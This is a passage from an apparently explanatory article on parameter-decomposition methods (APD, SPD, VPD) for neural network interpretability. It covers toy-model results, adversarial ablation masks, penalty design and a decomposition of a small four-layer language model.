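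SPD gave the same result for the input matrix, which it split into 100 subcomponents, one per feature. Its neuron contributions were closer to the target model's than APD's were, and no subcomponent showed signs of a second feature.

The two methods decomposed the output matrix differently. APD split it into 100 pieces, one for each feature. SPD returned 50 subcomponents, the fewest that can sum to a matrix of rank 50, and they were important together even when only one feature was present. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as a single mechanism that copies the layer's whole result back into the stream.

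| | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the input matrix | 100 | 100 |
| Parts of the output matrix | 100, one per feature | 50, all used together |
| Components in all, after grouping | 100 | 101 |
| Needed when one feature is present | 1 component | 51 subcomponents, or 2 components |

APD and SPD give almost the same total after grouping. But a single input needs one rank-one piece from the output matrix according to APD and 50 according to SPD, so the methods disagree about whether any of that matrix's computation is sparse.

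SPD's answer is better supported. On an input with one feature, its penalty on importance would be about 50 times lower for the output matrix if that feature needed one subcomponent instead of 50. Training still ended with 50, so unless it missed a better solution, splitting the matrix by feature must have increased the reconstruction error by more than it reduced the penalty. APD's settings did not allow SPD's answer. About 63% of inputs contain at least one feature, and each of these inputs would need the output block in addition to one component per feature. This would require an average of 1.63 components per input, but Braun and colleagues compared only k values of 1 and 1.28. APD's simplicity loss would also have penalized all 50 ranks of the block each time APD selected it.

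The network's geometry may explain why the input matrix splits and the output matrix does not. The input matrix reads from the residual stream, where 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their typical overlap is about 0.03, so a part that reads one feature hardly responds to the others. The output matrix reads from the 50 neurons, where the activation patterns of the 100 features overlap much more, so a part made for one feature would also respond to many others. In the pentagon network, a ReLU after the second matrix suppresses this kind of interference, but here nothing nonlinear follows the output matrix.

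### Who decides what the right answer is?

Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure whether the output matrix contained 100 mechanisms or one. The APD paper had concluded that there were 100. They now think there is one because SPD's decomposition reproduces the network more cleanly and agrees with a mathematical theory of such networks that was unpublished at the time. These are good reasons, but the answer now rests largely on SPD, so counting the output matrix among the known answers that SPD recovered would be circular.

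The researchers wrote the task themselves and could read every weight, but they could not tell from this how the computation was split among the weights. A network trained on a task with 100 functions does not necessarily have 100 mechanisms, and the researchers had also misjudged what this network was computing.

The problem lies in the residual stream. The 100 feature directions are only nearly perpendicular, so passing an input through W_E and its transpose returns each feature plus a small mixture of the others. To produce the correct output, the MLP layer therefore has to supply the ReLU functions and also a correction that cancels this mixture:

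ReLU(x) + (I − W_E W_Eᵀ)x

where I is the identity matrix and the rows of W_E are the feature directions. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, separated these two parts of the task. They found that the network's advantage over computing just 50 functions grew with the size of the mixing term and vanished when they removed it. The directions that the neurons use also lay mostly in a subspace that the mixing term determines. The network apparently beats the obvious solution by fitting the unintended correction, and it probably does not compute more ReLU functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues had suspected something of the kind. They chose the term "compressed computation" because they doubted that the network relied on sparse inputs in the way that true computation in superposition would.

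SPD should find 100 parts in any input matrix that responds to 100 rare and nearly perpendicular directions, whatever the neurons do afterward. The count of 100 input parts therefore measures how many features the layer handles separately at its input, which supports a weaker claim than that the layer computes 100 functions. The mixing term also fits well with SPD's undivided output matrix. When one feature is present, the correction for it affects all the other outputs, so there is no reason to expect that a piece of the matrix that writes to only one output would be enough.

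A less obvious weakness is that SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents available for each matrix of this network. It could not have returned more than 100 for the input matrix, so the run does not show that the count would stay at 100 if more were available. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) partly address this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their method decomposes only what a network uses on a chosen set of inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in one large part. They also found 100 input parts when they decomposed the same network in full. When they targeted three of the features, they recovered exactly three parts, and the method worked with as few as five subcomponents available. The three parts also stayed inactive when other features were present.

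### When the penalty is too strong

SPD's count of 50 output parts also depended on β₃, the coefficient that sets how strongly SPD penalizes importance. At 0.00001, the value Bushnaq and colleagues chose, the output matrix had 50 subcomponents that were always important together. At higher values, it split into roughly one subcomponent per feature, each with small importances for many other features. This looks like a blurred version of APD's answer, and the number of subcomponents was close to the maximum of 100. A researcher who did not know what to expect and chose too high a coefficient might have reported twice as many parts in the output matrix.

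The low importances and high reconstruction losses mentioned earlier would have been a warning. But decomposing a large network always leaves some reconstruction error, and it would be harder to say how much is too much.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of the splitting to a flaw in the method. The last step of each importance predictor multiplied negative numbers by 0.01 instead of turning them into 0. A raw value of −10 therefore became an importance of −0.1, and the mask could take any value from −0.1 to 1. With a negative mask, the rebuilt network subtracts part of a subcomponent, which isn't the kind of ablation the method is meant to perform. The designers had thought this harmless, since a subcomponent that doesn't affect the output should also be safe to multiply by a small negative number.

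Negative masks made training unstable. VPD therefore sets the importance to exactly 0 when running the network, and uses the slope of 0.01 only for gradients that would raise the importance. With this change, the splitting at high coefficients "largely disappears". That strengthens the case for treating the output matrix as one block, because it now stays whole at settings that used to split it. The coefficient still matters, since too low a value spoils the decomposition of the input matrix, a problem that negative masks did not cause.

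Here the count grew with the strength of the penalty, rather than with the size of the dictionary as in feature splitting. In both cases, the count depends on a choice made by the researcher. Researchers could see the error only because they knew what answer to expect for this network.

### Computations spread over several layers

Parameter components can span layers, so Braun and colleagues also split the 50 neurons evenly between two MLP layers and trained the network on the same 100 functions. They gave APD 200 components and expected half to go unused. APD again learned components for individual functions, with weights in both layers, but more components than before covered two functions. APD struggled with deeper networks.

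Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD to decompose the two-layer network and a new three-layer one with 102 functions and 17 neurons per layer. This time SPD had more than enough subcomponents, 400 for the two-layer network and 500 for the three-layer one. The number of components in the input matrices still matched the number of functions, which is better evidence than the one-layer run that the total levels off. The output matrices of all layers together formed one block.

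| Network | Neurons per layer | Components in the input matrices | Rank of the output block | Subcomponents needed for one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 50 | 100 | 50 | 51 |
| Two layers | 25 | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Three layers | 17 | 102 | 51 | 54 |

The last column follows from the others. In a deeper network, each function needs a subcomponent in every layer's input matrix, so the number of subcomponents per input rises even though the task is essentially the same, but the number of components per input is two in every row.

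SPD does not group subcomponents into components, so Bushnaq and colleagues did this in a separate step, grouping subcomponents that were important on the same inputs. This was easy because they knew which functions the network had learned and could present one feature at a time. Researchers have no such list of functions to guide the grouping in a language model.

The fit was also less exact than in the one-layer network. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions tended to be slightly larger than the target model's. The researchers could not explain this, but they suspect poor settings. Results for both deeper networks varied with the random starting point. This variation is manageable when researchers know what to look for, but without an expected answer they would have to compare several runs and decide which to believe.

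### A transformer that copies a token

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to a small transformer with two attention layers, each with one head, and no MLP layers. Its inputs are sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A marker token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the network has to predict the token that followed the first marker. For example, if a sequence contains "marker, 57" and ends with "marker", the right answer is 57.

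Solving this takes two steps. In the first layer, the position that holds 57 has to pick up the information that a marker came just before it. In the second layer, the final marker has to find the position with that information and copy the 57. This two-step mechanism is called an induction head, and larger language models use it to continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text.

An attention layer has a query matrix and a key matrix, which together determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, and a value matrix, which determines what it takes. Christensen and Smith gave SPD 100 subcomponents for each of the six matrices. The table shows how many SPD used in total and how many were active on average at each of the three positions that matter.

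| Matrix | Total used | At first marker | At token to copy | At final marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1 key | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Layer 1 value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 query | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 value | 11 | 0 | 5.05 | 0 |

The parts are active where the two-step account predicts. In the first layer, the token to copy provides the query, and the first marker provides the key and value. In the second layer, the final marker provides the query, and the token to copy provides the key and value. Christensen and Smith also found how the first step selects its target. The key matrix gives each token a key that matches the next position, so a query for a token's own position matches the token before it. When they removed the position information from the query, attention to the first marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

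SPD matched the target model's output with fewer rank-one pieces than a simpler method needed. The simpler method takes the singular value decomposition of every matrix and repeatedly deletes the piece whose removal does the least damage. The low counts therefore do not come merely from the matrices being easy to compress.

Every count here could be predicted from the task except the 11 subcomponents in the last matrix. Christensen and Smith believe this matrix needs a higher rank because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. That explains why it has more than one subcomponent, but not why it has 11 or why about five are active at a time. If the matrix were a single block, like the output matrix of the 50-neuron network, all 11 should be active on every sequence. If each token had its own mechanism, there should be 128 subcomponents, with one active at a time. SPD's result lies between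 these two cases, perhaps because groups of tokens share directions or because the decomposition has not fully converged. Christensen and Smith also used a leaky final step in their predictors, so the run is worth repeating with VPD's correction.

Their other measurements leave it unclear whether the rebuilt network's first layer works the same way as the target model's. The two networks' outputs were almost identical, with an error of about 0.0001. But the KL divergence between their attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer, compared with 0.002 in the second. The divergence would be 0.385 if, for example, the target model put all its attention on one position and the rebuilt network put 68% there.

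The mismatch may well be harmless. Training scored only the prediction at the end of the sequence, and that prediction doesn't depend on where most positions attend in the first layer. SPD can drop the query part at those positions, and a head with no active query or key parts spreads its attention evenly. The attention patterns would then differ without affecting the answer. If this is right, the decomposition describes how the network solves the task and leaves out whatever else its first layer does. Christensen and Smith caution that ground truth is hard to establish even for a toy transformer, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations, which SPD also trains on.

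### A network with a spare mechanism

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy transformer in which the correct number of mechanisms is unusually clear. It reads a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign and has to repeat the number. During training, they switched off each of its two attention layers 40% of the time, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn to copy the number without the other. A final projection after the two layers is always necessary.

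A complete decomposition would include the copying mechanisms of both layers. To check whether theirs did, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each subcomponent from the full network and, separately, from a reduced network containing only the parts marked as active. If removing a subcomponent does much more damage in the reduced network, something outside the active parts must have been able to do the same job. They flagged subcomponents whose removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full network and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

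Many of the attention subcomponents met this condition, so the decomposition had missed copies of the mechanism in the weights. This happens because of the penalty on importance, which requires only one of two parts that do the same job to count as important. The decomposition therefore gives a fair count of the parts the network needs but undercounts the parts it has. Deleting the listed parts to erase a fact from a model could leave a working copy behind.

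### What separable tasks can test

Except for the two transformers, all these networks learned tasks in which each output depends on one feature and features appear independently, each on 1% or 5% of inputs. On almost every input, most of the network is unnecessary. The low per-input counts were therefore built into the data, and recovering them shows that a method can find sparse structure when it exists. These experiments provide no evidence about whether a language model has such structure.

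The right answer also depends on the data the researcher uses. Vigouroux and Sharkey returned to the pentagon network with the identity matrix and chose feature 2 as the only target. Their method found one subcomponent in the identity matrix, which passes on only the direction of feature 2. When they chose features 1, 2 and 3 with the same weights, it recovered the whole rank-two matrix. Plain SPD did worse when given only feature 2. It got that column right but filled the others with arbitrary values, because no input used them. A count of a language model's mechanisms therefore describes the network on a particular collection of text, and rare kinds of text may use parts of the network that the decomposition has never had to reproduce correctly.

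Toy models are most useful for exposing mistakes, and they have revealed cases of both too many parts and too few. APD found too many parts in the output matrix of the 50-neuron network, as did SPD when the penalty was too strong. The network with a spare mechanism yielded too few, and in theory SPD's penalty would also leave 64 separate circuits merged into eight parts in one hand-designed network. But passing these tests did not guarantee success on larger networks. Bushnaq and colleagues report that random masks were enough in many toy settings, but that trying the same approach on language models revealed several pathologies they had missed.

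Another limitation of the toy models is that most of their parts are needed either on 1% to 5% of inputs, like the columns for single features, or whenever the network has anything to compute, like the identity and output blocks. Many mechanisms in a language model could fall between these extremes and have partly overlapping uses, such as one that handles plural nouns and another that handles the subjects of sentences. The closest example in these experiments is the second value matrix of the induction transformer, where about five of 11 parts are active at a time, but nobody knows the right answer for that matrix.

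## Why must unused parts be removable in every combination?

Removing the unimportant parts, in any combination and by any amount, must leave the output the same. SPD tested this with random masks, which proved too weak a test for language models, so Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD to test it much more strictly. A weaker test would remove all the unimportant parts together and check the output once. The choice of test can completely change the number of mechanisms counted for each input.

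### Two parts that cancel

Suppose a language model gives "her" a probability of 80% and "his" 20%. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each word. Part A raises the score for "her" by 3, and part B lowers it by 3. Removing both parts leaves the probability of "her" at 80%. Removing only A lowers it to 17%, and removing only B raises it to 99%.

If the two masks are m_A and m_B, their combined effect on the score is 3(m_A − m_B), so the output is right only when the masks are equal. The all-at-once test uses only the pair (0, 0), which leaves the output right, so it counts neither part as needed. The any-combination rule covers every pair of values from 0 to 1. If both parts had importance g, the worst permitted masks would shift the score by 3(1 − g), so both importances must be close to 1 and both parts count as needed.

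It may seem wrong to count parts that have no net effect. If both parts are in the same matrix and write the same direction u, training can avoid the cost by merging them:

u v_Aᵀ + u v_Bᵀ = u (v_A + v_B)ᵀ

The merged part reads a value of zero on this input, so any fraction of it can be removed without changing the output. If A and B are in different layers, they can't merge into one rank-one part, and the network produces an effect and then undoes it. A description that left out both would predict the output correctly but misdescribe the computation.

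*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from February 2026, shows how misleading it can be to remove all unused parts at once. It examines a pruning method by Gao and colleagues, which looks for a small set of nodes (individual activations) that can perform a task with all other nodes switched off. About 10 nodes were enough to complete prompts like "when leo ran to the beach" with the right pronoun. The post also tested a nonsensical task, in which the right continuation was "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time.

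In a comment on the post, a parameter decomposition researcher attributed such results to cancellation. Someone free to choose which nodes to remove can pick important ones whose effects cancel in a way that produces the desired answer. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, because in the post's experiments pruned networks also benefited from a normalization step that amplifies weak signals, and circuits became much larger when this step was held fixed.

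Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem in their own method. If the network that keeps only the important subcomponents is trained directly to match the target model's output, it easily learns to do so almost perfectly without capturing any more of the target model's computation. In their post announcing VPD, they argue that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which remove nodes at random or just look for the largest set they can remove.

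### A lookup table with a perfect score

The lookup table described earlier is a more extreme case. It has one invented component for each data point and a remainder to make the sum correct. Building it requires only the target model's outputs, so it can't reveal anything about how the model computes them.

The smallest example is a network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input. With 1,000 data points, the table could have 1,000 components equal to 2 and a remainder of −1,998. Together these sum to 2, and on each data point a single component gives the right output. But switching one other component back on makes the weight 4, and switching on all 1,000 without the remainder makes it 2,000. The table therefore fails the any-combination rule, while the obvious decomposition, a single component equal to 2, satisfies it. Both have a per-input count of one, but the total count is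 1,000 for the table and one for the obvious decomposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the rule stops a decomposition from splitting general machinery into many specialized components that each store one answer. Random masks would also rule out this particular table, since they would set the weight to anything from about −1,000 to 1,000.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

The same rule makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose the network needs the set of components S₁ on input x₁ and the set S₂ on input x₂. A network built from the union of the two sets should then work on both inputs. With θᵢ for component i, this means:

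f(x₁ | Σ_{i∈S₁} θᵢ) ≈ f(x₁ | Σ_{i∈S₁∪S₂} θᵢ)

f(x₂ | Σ_{i∈S₂} θᵢ) ≈ f(x₂ | Σ_{i∈S₁∪S₂} θᵢ)

This follows because any component in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁. The rule allows it to be switched on or off there, so adding it does no harm.

Under the weaker test, the cancelling pair breaks this property. On the first input, A and B cancel, so neither is in S₁. If the second input needs only A, the union contains A without B, and the prediction on the first input changes from 80% to 99%.

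In principle, researchers could explain individual predictions, combine those explanations into an account of a narrow behavior such as closing brackets, and then combine such accounts until they cover the whole model. The total count also combines results across inputs, since it includes every component used anywhere in the data. It describes the network's machinery only if these components can operate together, and the lookup table's 1,000 components can't.

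### What random masks miss

Random masks fail when many small effects can add up. Suppose 10,000 parts are unimportant on some input. When fully present, half of them each raise a score by 0.001 and the other half each lower it by 0.001, so together they have no effect. Random masks between 0 and 1 shift the score by an amount with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.001² / 12) ≈ 0.03

where 1/12 is the variance of a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.03 changes the odds of a token by about 3%. But removing every part that raises the score and keeping every part that lowers it shifts the score by 5,000 × 0.001 = 5, which changes the odds by a factor of about 150.

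Drawing more random masks would not reveal this, because even a shift of 1 has a probability below 1 in 10⁸⁶. Masks were drawn for only about 13 billion positions during the language model's training run, which had 400,000 steps, each with 64 texts of 512 tokens.

Random masks also rarely remove nearly all the unimportant parts at once, which is the case that readers of a decomposition care about most. The average of 10,000 random masks is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51, so the unimportant parts are still present at about half strength on average. This may explain why the rebuilt network's predictions were worse when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their language-model run without adversarial masks. The difference was especially large when the unimportant subcomponents were almost fully removed.

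### Searching for harmful masks

VPD searches for harmful masks by gradient ascent. It computes the masks with SPD's formula, m = g + (1 − g) · r, but instead of drawing r at random, it adjusts r to increase the divergence D between the rebuilt network's output and the target model's. A basic version of the update is

r ← clip( r + η · ∂D/∂r )

where η sets the step size and "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. In the example with 10,000 parts, once the score has moved slightly in one direction, the gradient pushes each r toward whichever end of its range moves the score further. The search can therefore approach a shift of 5 that random draws would never find.

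After the search, training changes the subcomponents and the importance predictor to reduce the damage. The adversarial loss is

L_adversarial = max over r of D( f(x | W′(r)), f(x | W) )

where W′(r) stands for the masked weights. The search only approximates this maximum. Starting from scratch at every step would be slow, so VPD keeps the values of r from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. Each update moves r by roughly 0.01, so going from the middle of the range to one end takes about 50 updates, or 17 training steps.

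Reusing the values might train the decomposition to resist one attack while leaving it vulnerable to others. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new search on each batch and run it for more steps.

VPD still uses random masks, which prevent training from stalling early on and from concentrating too heavily on the worst cases. On each run, it masks a random subset of the matrices, from one to all of them. The random test therefore takes only one masked run per batch, instead of a separate run for every matrix as in SPD.

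VPD also replaces SPD's many small importance predictors with a single transformer that reads the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text. Based on its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it was built to analyze. A predictor this powerful could probably find selections of parts that give the right output for the wrong reasons, so the adversarial test matters more.

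### The remainder

The extra part that VPD adds to each matrix to make the sum exact is called the delta component:

Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ

This remainder can have a high rank and could contain hidden computation, as in the lookup table. VPD therefore fixes its causal importance at 0 on every input. The random and adversarial masks can remove any amount of it, and the output should not change.

These tests are imperfect, so VPD also keeps SPD's faithfulness loss, which is now the average squared entry of the remainders (L_remainder in the full objective below). At the end of the language-model run, this loss was 0.0000024, which means a typical error of about 0.0015 per weight.

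### Sixty-four circuits in eight parts

A decomposition can withstand every permitted ablation and still give too low a count of mechanisms. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes a hand-designed network in which this can happen. Each layer is divided into blocks of neurons, and each circuit has its own pair of blocks. Only one circuit is active at a time. Its intermediate results alternate between its two blocks from layer to layer, while strongly negative inputs keep all the other blocks at zero.

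Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of 21 neurons. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same starting neurons or the same target neurons. If eight parts read the same direction v but write different directions, their sum is still rank one:

u₁vᵀ + u₂vᵀ + … + u₈vᵀ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₈)vᵀ

The merged part writes to all eight target blocks, but the network keeps seven of them at zero anyway, so eight merged parts can replace the original 64.

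The penalty on importance does not prevent this merger. Only one circuit is active at a time, so each matrix needs one part per input whether or not the circuits are merged. If two circuits in a group were sometimes active together, merging them would lower the penalty. The adversarial masks don't prevent the merger either, because the merged part is fully important whenever the network uses any of the circuits in it. The merger makes the total number of parts too low by a factor of eight.

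This problem may have occurred in practice with VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that subcomponents in some decompositions seemed to contribute to two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed strongly along the direction they read and the other when it pointed strongly the opposite way.

To separate such computations, VPD charges more per use for parts that it uses often. Let s_c be the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over all positions in a batch. If every importance is 0 or 1, this is simply the number of positions that need the subcomponent. With B texts of T tokens each, the two penalties are

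L_importance = (1/BT) Σ s_c

L_frequency = (1/BT) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

For example, suppose eight circuits are each active at 100 positions in a batch, never two at once. Before dividing by BT, the penalties are:

| Decomposition | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One merged part | 800 | 7,717 |
| Eight separate parts | 800 | 5,327 |

The importance penalty is the same for both, while the frequency penalty favors separation. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the frequency penalty's form mainly by trial and error, but they give an argument for it from description length. Rounding a subcomponent's values adds a small error each time the network uses it, so a subcomponent that is used more often needs more precise values to keep the total damage below a fixed limit. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, four times as many uses require one more bit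 per value. In general, the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses.

The frequency penalty also makes the total count depend more on the researcher's choices. Suppose one part handles all nouns but reads singular and plural nouns from different directions. VPD could split this part in two without increasing the importance penalty, and the split would lower the frequency penalty. Whether these are two mechanisms is debatable. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend a frequency coefficient of about half the importance coefficient, and report that too low a value tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. They are not confident that the frequency penalty is the best choice.

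The full objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

L_VPD = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

| Loss | What it discourages | Coefficient in the language-model run |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Damage from deliberately chosen masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic | Damage from random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Many parts needed on one input | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Parts needed on many inputs | 0.0001 |
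| Remainder | Weights left outside the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to s_c, but at p = 0.4 it adds 0.16. So the penalty is easy to optimize at first. Later it becomes closer to a count of the subcomponents in use, which pushes small importances to zero.

### How much robustness is enough?

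The calculation with 10,000 parts can also support the opposite complaint. Suppose the parts belong to circuits that the network isn't using, and each shift of 0.001 is accidental interference from superposition. The network works because these shifts largely cancel, but an unrestricted adversary can produce a shift of 5 by removing only the parts that push one way.

If training had to keep the worst shift below 0.1, it could leave at most about 100 parts unimportant in each direction. The other 9,800 would have to count as important despite doing nothing useful on this input, so an input that needed 20 parts would have a count of 9,820. The count is too low when the adversary is too weak and can be far too high when it is too strong.

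Bushnaq and colleagues try to separate the two cases by looking at many inputs at once. Interference should vary between inputs, while a real flaw in the decomposition should cause similar damage on many of them. When evaluating VPD, they therefore restrict the adversary to one set of values of r for a whole batch. In training, each place in the batch has its own values, but these carry over to new texts at every step, so they are hard to tailor to one text.

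The example shows that sharing masks across inputs reduces the effect of noise without hiding systematic flaws. If each part's shift has a random direction on each input, masks chosen for one input move its score by 5 but typically move another input's score by only about 0.07. The masks that push 100 scores furthest in the same direction move them by about 0.4 on average, and with 10,000 inputs this falls to about 0.04. But if each part's shift has the same direction on every input, one set of masks moves every score by 5.

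Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how long the adversary should search for harmful masks. More steps find more of them, and the decomposition of the language model withstands a short search much better than a long one. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if the removals people actually want to make are unlikely to cause trouble on the inputs they care about. For example, someone might remove subcomponents to erase a model's knowledge of biology. They would not choose them based on accidental interference in a sentence about cooking, so a mask tuned to that interference is not a realistic threat.

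This is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it doesn't give a unique number of mechanisms. Researchers with different plans could demand different amounts of robustness and get different counts from the same weights. The standard is also hard to apply before anyone knows how the decomposition will be used. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the "inactive" circuits are somewhat involved in the output. They think a short list that omits these circuits is mostly faithful and usually worth the small loss of accuracy.

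A real model offers some evidence that there may be no natural cutoff between used and unused parts. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) studies a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights, and rewrites it as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised cross-entropy by only 0.01, while removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The paper also closely examines the connections from the token "IN" to the output. Their effects ranged over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between those that mattered and those that did not.

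These connections are not parameter subcomponents, and the study removed the same ones on every input and did not use an adversary. Still, if subcomponents behave similarly, any sharp division between important and unimportant ones will be partly a matter of choice. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future predictors could instead estimate which parts to keep at each level of accuracy, so that one decomposition would provide both short, rough descriptions and longer, more exact ones.

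### Testing pieces of a component separately

VPD's test can also be too strict because it gives each subcomponent its own mask, even when several subcomponents form a single parameter component. It therefore tests combinations in which only part of the component is present. The natural test would multiply all of the component's subcomponents by the same mask.

If A and B, the cancelling pair, are separate components, each must be important. If they form one component with a shared mask m, its effect on the score is m(3 − 3) = 0 for every m, so it is unimportant. For the same weights and input, the number of important components is therefore two or zero, depending on the grouping.

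Testing subcomponents separately can make parts look important when they are not, but it cannot miss a component that the network needs, because subcomponents that can be removed in any combination can also be removed as a group. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, when the importances are already fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice, but suggest that future methods could learn the groups during training and use them to choose the masks.

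## How many parts does a small language model use?

The toy networks learned tasks made of separate functions, so the small number of parts they used per input was partly a result of the task design. Ordinary text is a harder test because nobody designed it to require only a few functions at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small transformer on part of the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code, and then decomposed it with VPD.

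The model has four layers and about 67 million weights. About 39 million of these form the embedding table, which turns each of 50,277 tokens into a list of 768 activations and, used in reverse, turns the final activations into scores for the next token. VPD decomposed only the other 28 million weights, which form 24 matrices. Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 by 768 (query, key, value and output), one MLP matrix that feeds 3,072 neurons, and another that turns the neurons' outputs back into 768 activations.

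### Ten thousand in all, 205 at a time

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning that each had an average causal importance above one in a million over the data. On average, 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above zero at each position in a text, or about 2.1% of those alive.

| Layer | Available | Alive | Used per position | Share of alive ones in use |
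|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Layer 1 has less than a quarter as many alive subcomponents as layer 0, and layer 3 accounts for almost half of the subcomponents in use at a typical position. Perhaps the first and last layers need many specialized parts because the first deals with individual tokens and the last with specific predictions, but the counts alone are not enough to confirm this.

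The following comparisons are arithmetic on the published matrix sizes, not figures from Bushnaq and colleagues. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so their ranks add up to at most 18,432. The 205 subcomponents in use on an input are 1.1% of that total, or between eight and nine per matrix on average. Storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers in an MLP matrix and 1,536 in an attention matrix, so 205 of them contain at most 787,200 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million weights. This doesn't mean that the other 97% of the weights are idle, because a subcomponent can affect every entry of its matrix. The percentage measures only how compactly the parts in use can be written down. The number of subcomponents used per input is therefore far below the total rank, as one would expect if the model uses only a few of its parts at a time.

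The total of roughly 10,000 subcomponents is less impressive. It is 54% of the combined rank and not far below the 12,288 MLP neurons already built into the model, though Goodfire describes it as relatively few. It also leaves out the embedding table. The SPD researchers expected such tables to split into one mechanism per token, which would add about 50,000 to this model's total but only one to the count at each position when the table is used to read in a token.

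With a total below the combined rank, the alive subcomponents cannot add up to the full matrices unless many of the matrices have less than full rank, which is unusual after training. The rest of the weights must be in dead subcomponents and the remainders. If the decomposition is right, the model hardly needs those weights on this kind of text.

The figure of 205 subcomponents is for a single position. To predict the next token, the model also uses what it computed at earlier positions, so a whole prediction can depend on more than 205.

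### How much of the model do the important parts reproduce?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the important subcomponents behave like the model by rebuilding the network in several ways, always without the remainders, and measuring how well it predicted new text. For the rows with a threshold, they kept the subcomponents above it whole and removed all others.

| What the rebuilt network contains | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
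|---|---|---|
| Target model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With every subcomponent present, the network performs almost as well as the target model. Removing the subcomponents assigned zero importance raises cross-entropy from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they still contribute something. Random masks do less harm because they leave these subcomponents at about half strength on average. Raising the importance threshold for removal from 0 to 0.1 adds only another 0.01 to cross-entropy, which suggests that some of the 205 matter very little and that a stricter count would be lower.

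The last column converts each loss into the fraction of total training compute that the target model had used when its own cross-entropy was equally high. The model trained for 100,000 steps with a constant batch size, so 11.8% corresponds to about step 11,800. A network that keeps only the important subcomponents predicts text roughly as well as the target model did after an eighth of its training.

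Both this figure and the 0.23 increase in cross-entropy are accurate, though this figure sounds much worse. The increase means that the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. Models improve quickly at first and slowly later, so near the end of training a tiny difference in cross-entropy represents a lot of compute. The step from 2.71 to 2.72 alone accounts for 17.6 percentage points. The compute comparison still understates the gap, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was close to its maximum at step 11,800. In a training run meant to end there, the rate would normally have been lowered by then, and the model would have reached a lower cross-entropy.

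Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published figure of this kind, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries. It recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD does about as well or better while replacing all 24 matrices at once. But GPT-4 is a far larger model, and the comparison is fair only if both models were trained with similar compute efficiency.

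Cross-entropy may also understate how much the predictions change. In the final evaluation, random masks on a random selection of the matrices gave an average KL divergence of 0.24, while random masks on all of them raised cross-entropy by only 0.13. Apparently some of the changes raised the probability of the token that came next, as in the earlier example of "her" and "his".

These results support the idea that a small set of parts performs most of the model's computation at each position, but the set is not complete. The figure of 205 depends on the importance penalty, which sets the trade-off between a smaller set and greater accuracy.

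### What a long search can break

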